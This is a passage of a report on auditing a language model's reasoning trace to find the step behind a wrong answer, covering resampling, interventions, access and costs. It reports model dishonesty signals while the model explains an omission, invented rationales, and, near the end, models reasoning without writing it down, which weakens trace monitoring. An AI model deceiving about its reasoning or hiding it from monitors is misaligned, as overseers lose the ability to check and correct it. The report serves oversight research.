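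Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in Qwen3-8B's hidden states. While the model was explaining an omission, its states correlated with a direction linked to flattering users (up to 0.56) and with one linked to dishonesty (up to 0.41). These are the highest values across the items, and the researchers don't compare them with values for honest explanations. There were few honest explanations to use, because Qwen3-8B gave the hostile hint as its reason only 1% of the time.

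Asking another model to explain the error has a different weakness. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) had models write the reasoning that might have led a student to a known wrong answer. Sometimes the model solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to get the wrong answer. In one case, it correctly reached 10 and then subtracted something for no reason to get 4. A model asked to explain "20 − 12 = 9" could invent a reason in the same way, so an explanation that fits the 9 may not be the real one.

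### Comparisons that could explain the error

To find out why the model gave 9 a probability of 0.05, an auditor has to alter a possible cause and check whether the probability changes. The auditor could do this with three kinds of comparison.

The auditor can give the model many versions of the problem and compare the probability of a wrong digit at the same point in each. If that probability is about 0.05 whenever the subtraction requires borrowing and 0.001 otherwise, borrowing is part of the explanation. If it falls when the pencils cost £2 and Ana buys six, the 3 in the original problem may have interfered. Each version should change only one thing, and the auditor needs more than one pair of prompts because small changes in wording can also shift the probabilities.

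**Training checkpoints.** Developers often save copies of a model during training, and the auditor can run the same question and first step through each copy. If the probability of 9 jumps from 0.001 to 0.05 during one stage, something in that stage probably caused the weakness. *InT* made a similar comparison after fine-tuning a model on the paper's replacement steps. The average probability of such steps rose, including on problems that weren't in the training data. In Jiang and colleagues' medical audit, the distilled model got a larger share of its steps wrong than the original model did. But a training stage changes many things at once, so researchers would have to repeat the training without particular examples to show that those examples caused the weakness.

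**Internal interventions.** The auditor can weaken or strengthen a feature inside the model and see whether the probability of 9 falls. The CRV paper reports two errors corrected by changing how active a multiplication feature was. The feature has to affect the error and not just predict it, and it is disputed whether the error signals that probes detect do so. Changing other features by the same amount would help show that the effect is specific to the first.

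Internal interventions can show which part of the model's computation produced the 9, but not how the model came to compute that way. Comparing training checkpoints can show when the weakness appeared without explaining how it works. A full explanation would need both kinds of evidence for the same error, and none of these studies provides both for an error the model made on its own.

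## How is an audit carried out, and what access does it need?

An audit of one wrong answer starts with low-compute measurements on every step, then uses most of its computation on the few steps that look suspicious. A full audit needs the whole trace and a model that will continue it from any point, and outsiders can't get either from the leading closed models.

### Seven stages

The seven-stage sequence below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately. None of the studies described so far ran every stage on one trace.

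1. Fix the segmentation rule. Choose how to divide the trace before seeing any scores, and keep a second rule for comparison. If sentences and paragraphs lead to different suspects, report the stretch of text that covers both.
2. Score every step. Low scores only nominate suspects, and high scores throughout don't end the audit, because they can hide a habitual error. Drop any score that finds errors no better than step length or position does on labelled traces from similar tasks.
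3. Plot the answer trajectory. The search for a single turning point stops here if the correct answer was already very unlikely at the start, if it lost ground gradually, or if it was still the likeliest answer at the end. In the last case, the model simply drew an unlucky final answer.
4. Choose suspects and controls. Suspects are the steps with the lowest scores or the largest jumps, plus the first error that a checker finds. For each one, pick a control step of similar length and position that no method has flagged.
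5. Resample or correct the chosen steps. Draw new continuations for this, because the largest of 100 noisy jumps will usually shrink when measured again. If the model nearly always writes the step, correct it instead. If the controls move the answer as much as the suspects do, the audit has found nothing special about the suspects.
6. Check the labels independently. Ask two people who haven't seen the scores to mark the first false step. If they choose different steps, the audit can name only a range. If both say that the suspect is true, it may be a turning point without being an error.
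7. Report the uncertainty. Give an interval for each effect, the number of steps tested and the segmentation rule. Testing 100 harmless steps at the usual 5% level would flag about five by chance.

Suppose an auditor reaches stage 5 with the pencil trace, takes S2 as the suspect and S1 as the control, and draws 50 new continuations from each cut.

| Continue from | Answers of 4, out of 50 |
|---|---|
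| Just before S1 | 46 |
| Just after S1, which is also just before S2 | 45 |
| Just after S2 | 3 |
| S2 with the 9 changed to an 8 | 49 |

S2 lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.84 (95% interval about 0.73 to 0.95). S1 lowers it by 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13), so S1 could have a small effect, but one much smaller than S2's.

Without the correction in the last row, 45 of 50 continuations were right. The correction therefore raises the share of right answers by only 0.08 over a second attempt, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.17. The auditor can conclude that S2 led to the wrong answer, but not that the model needed to be given the right subtraction.

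### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Check whether steps are true, compare traces, check that the answer follows from the trace | Measure how sure the model was, or which step changed the odds |
| Token probabilities | Also compute token scores and entropy | Test the effect of a step |
| Continuing a trace | Plot the answer trajectory, resample steps, edit and correct them | Read or change hidden states |
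| Weights | All of the above, plus probes, patching and steering | Find out which training stage produced a weakness, unless earlier checkpoints are available |

A service could let an auditor see token probabilities without letting them continue a trace, or the reverse. An auditor who can only send questions to a model can still ask the same question 50 times to get the first point of the answer trajectory, or change a premise to see whether the final answer depends on it.

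### What it costs

Take a trace of 5,000 tokens divided into 100 steps. A continuation from an early step has to rewrite almost the whole trace and one from a late step hardly any of it, so the average continuation is about 2,500 tokens long. With 50 continuations per step, the auditor needs

100 steps × 50 continuations × 2,500 tokens = 12.5 million tokens

That is as much text as 2,500 complete traces. For a sense of the expense, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. (The price serves only as a scale here, since that model's traces can't be continued from a chosen step.)

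| Test | Tokens generated | Cost at $40 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores for every step | None, if the software saved the probabilities | Almost nothing |
| One forced answer of ten tokens per step | 1,000 | $0.04 |
| 50 continuations from each of ten cuts | 1.25 million | $50 |
| 50 continuations from every step | 12.5 million | $500 |

The model also has to read the trace up to the cut for each continuation. That would add about 12.5 million input tokens, or $100 at the same model's full input price, but reusing stored computations would reduce the cost to a few dollars.

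Testing ten scattered steps instead of all 100 saves less than 90% of the tokens, because measuring a step's effect takes a cut on each side of it. Ten scattered steps therefore need 20 cuts and 2.5 million tokens, whereas neighboring steps in the full curve share cuts. A test of ten steps may also miss the decisive one. If one step in 100 decided the answer, ten steps picked at random would have a 10% chance of including it. Picking the ten least confident steps should improve those odds for an unlucky slip, but could make them worse for a habitual error. Ten steps are also too few to reveal a gradual drift. Even at a tested step, 50 continuations on each side are too few to distinguish a shift of 0.08 from noise.

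It is better to space the ten cuts evenly. If the chance of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between the cuts at steps 40 and 50, nine more cuts in between will show at which step it fell. This takes roughly 2.5 million tokens, a fifth of the number needed for a full audit. It would miss an error that the model made and repaired between two cuts, but such an error probably didn't cause the wrong answer.

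Long traces cost much more to resample. If steps stay the same size, a trace ten times as long has ten times as many cuts, and each continuation is ten times as long. Fully resampling a 50,000-token trace would therefore take 1.25 billion tokens, or $50,000 at the same price. For traces of that length, an auditor has to choose which cuts to resample from.

### Closed models

The companies that make the leading closed models don't release the full trace. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, developers using GPT-6.2 Astra and related models can request a summary of the reasoning and get the reasoning itself only as an encrypted item. They can send this item back so that the model can continue from where it stopped, but they can't read it. Starting with GPT-6.2, the service also removes the item if someone has inserted or edited anything earlier in the conversation.

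Anthropic's arrangement is similar. The visible thinking text is a summary, and many models omit it by default, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the reasoning comes in encrypted blocks tied to the conversation that produced them. If a developer changes the preceding messages, tools or instructions, the service returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the block and lets the model answer without it. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 also work only in the account that created them or one linked to it. These rules are meant to prevent distillation, since editing the earlier conversation is a common way to extract hidden reasoning for training another model. They also prevent an auditor from changing one step and observing what follows.

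Developers used to give outsiders more access to a model's reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Claude Fable 5.2 also doesn't allow prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply, so outsiders can't use it to insert text even into the visible answer.

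Token probabilities are also hard to get. OpenAI's service didn't support them for reasoning text, but *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on the company's developer forum, describes getting them for visible answers by setting reasoning effort to "none". Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that this worked on GPT-5.4 but not reliably on its smaller variants. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the "none" setting, so the workaround probably fails there.

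A summary is a poor substitute for a trace because it can leave out the error. The pencil trace might be summarized as "worked out the change, then halved it", which omits the false 9 and would also describe a correct solution. A summary may also combine or skip steps, so a step the auditor marks in it may not match a single step in the original.

Open-weight models don't have these restrictions. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how software should pass on the full trace from the company's open models. Anyone running these models can cut, edit and continue the trace. An auditor could ask an open model to continue from a closed model's summary, but the result would reflect the open model's behavior.

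### Stored transcripts

Sometimes the auditor has only a saved transcript and can't rerun the model. The auditor can still check consistency, meaning whether the answer follows from the written reasoning. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) uses a judge model for this. Consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because the written reasoning can support an answer that the model reached in some other way. Detecting that kind of unfaithfulness requires an experiment.

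The scanner looks for six kinds of inconsistency:

- The text doesn't engage with the question.
- It argues for incompatible conclusions.
- It is too confused to reach a conclusion.
- It reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another.
- It raises points that the answer ignores.
- It is too thin to have produced such a specific answer.

The pencil trace would pass because 4.50 follows from S3. The scanner doesn't check whether steps are true, so it can't detect the error in S2. It would flag a trace that concluded 4.50 but was followed by an answer of 4, which is how a silent repair appears in a transcript.

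Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, many of them real transcripts altered to contain an inconsistency. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 96% of the scanner's flags were correct and it found 71% of the inconsistencies. It never correctly identified the type in which conclusions are incompatible. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, it found only 39% of the inconsistencies. More than half of the test transcripts were inconsistent. Inconsistencies are rarer in ordinary collections, so a larger share of flags there would probably be false.

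The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of transcripts from three models taking AI safety tests, depending on the model and the test. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. Most of those flags were for thin reasoning, but Google's service had returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been more detailed. In one flagged case, the summary ended with "evaluation" as the preferred answer, but the model answered "pretraining". The model may have switched answers again in a passage that the summary left out.

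Settings can also determine whether a transcript contains any reasoning to scan. Santano had to exclude GPT-5.4 because its transcripts had none: the software hadn't specified a reasoning effort, and the model's default was "none". An auditor should therefore record the settings along with the transcript. Otherwise, a reader could take an empty trace to mean that the model answered without thinking.

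### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Even full access to a trace doesn't help much if the model did the important reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated, in the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

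One such property is the need to write reasoning down. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. These problems would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

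The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect monitoring through the trace to get harder as models improve. They found that models reason better without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give models more control over what their traces contain. They call the ability to reason without a trace and the ability to control its contents imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

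An audit is most likely to blame a written step wrongly when the model can reach its answer, right or wrong, without writing out its reasoning. The wrong answer may already be settled before the first step, in which case the first false sentence didn't cause it. The auditor can check this by having the model answer many times without a trace. If it gives the same wrong answer about as often as it does with one, there is no reason to blame a written step. Outsiders can't easily run this check on the newest closed models, because GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept a reasoning effort of "none" and Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't let users turn thinking off.

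Problems far beyond what a model can solve without writing out its reasoning are safer to audit, because the model still has to write some of it down. But it may do more of the reasoning between written lines. A stronger model might write only "Ana has £4.50 left" for the whole pencil problem. Resampling could show that this line settled the answer, but an auditor couldn't find the faulty subtraction because the model didn't write it down.
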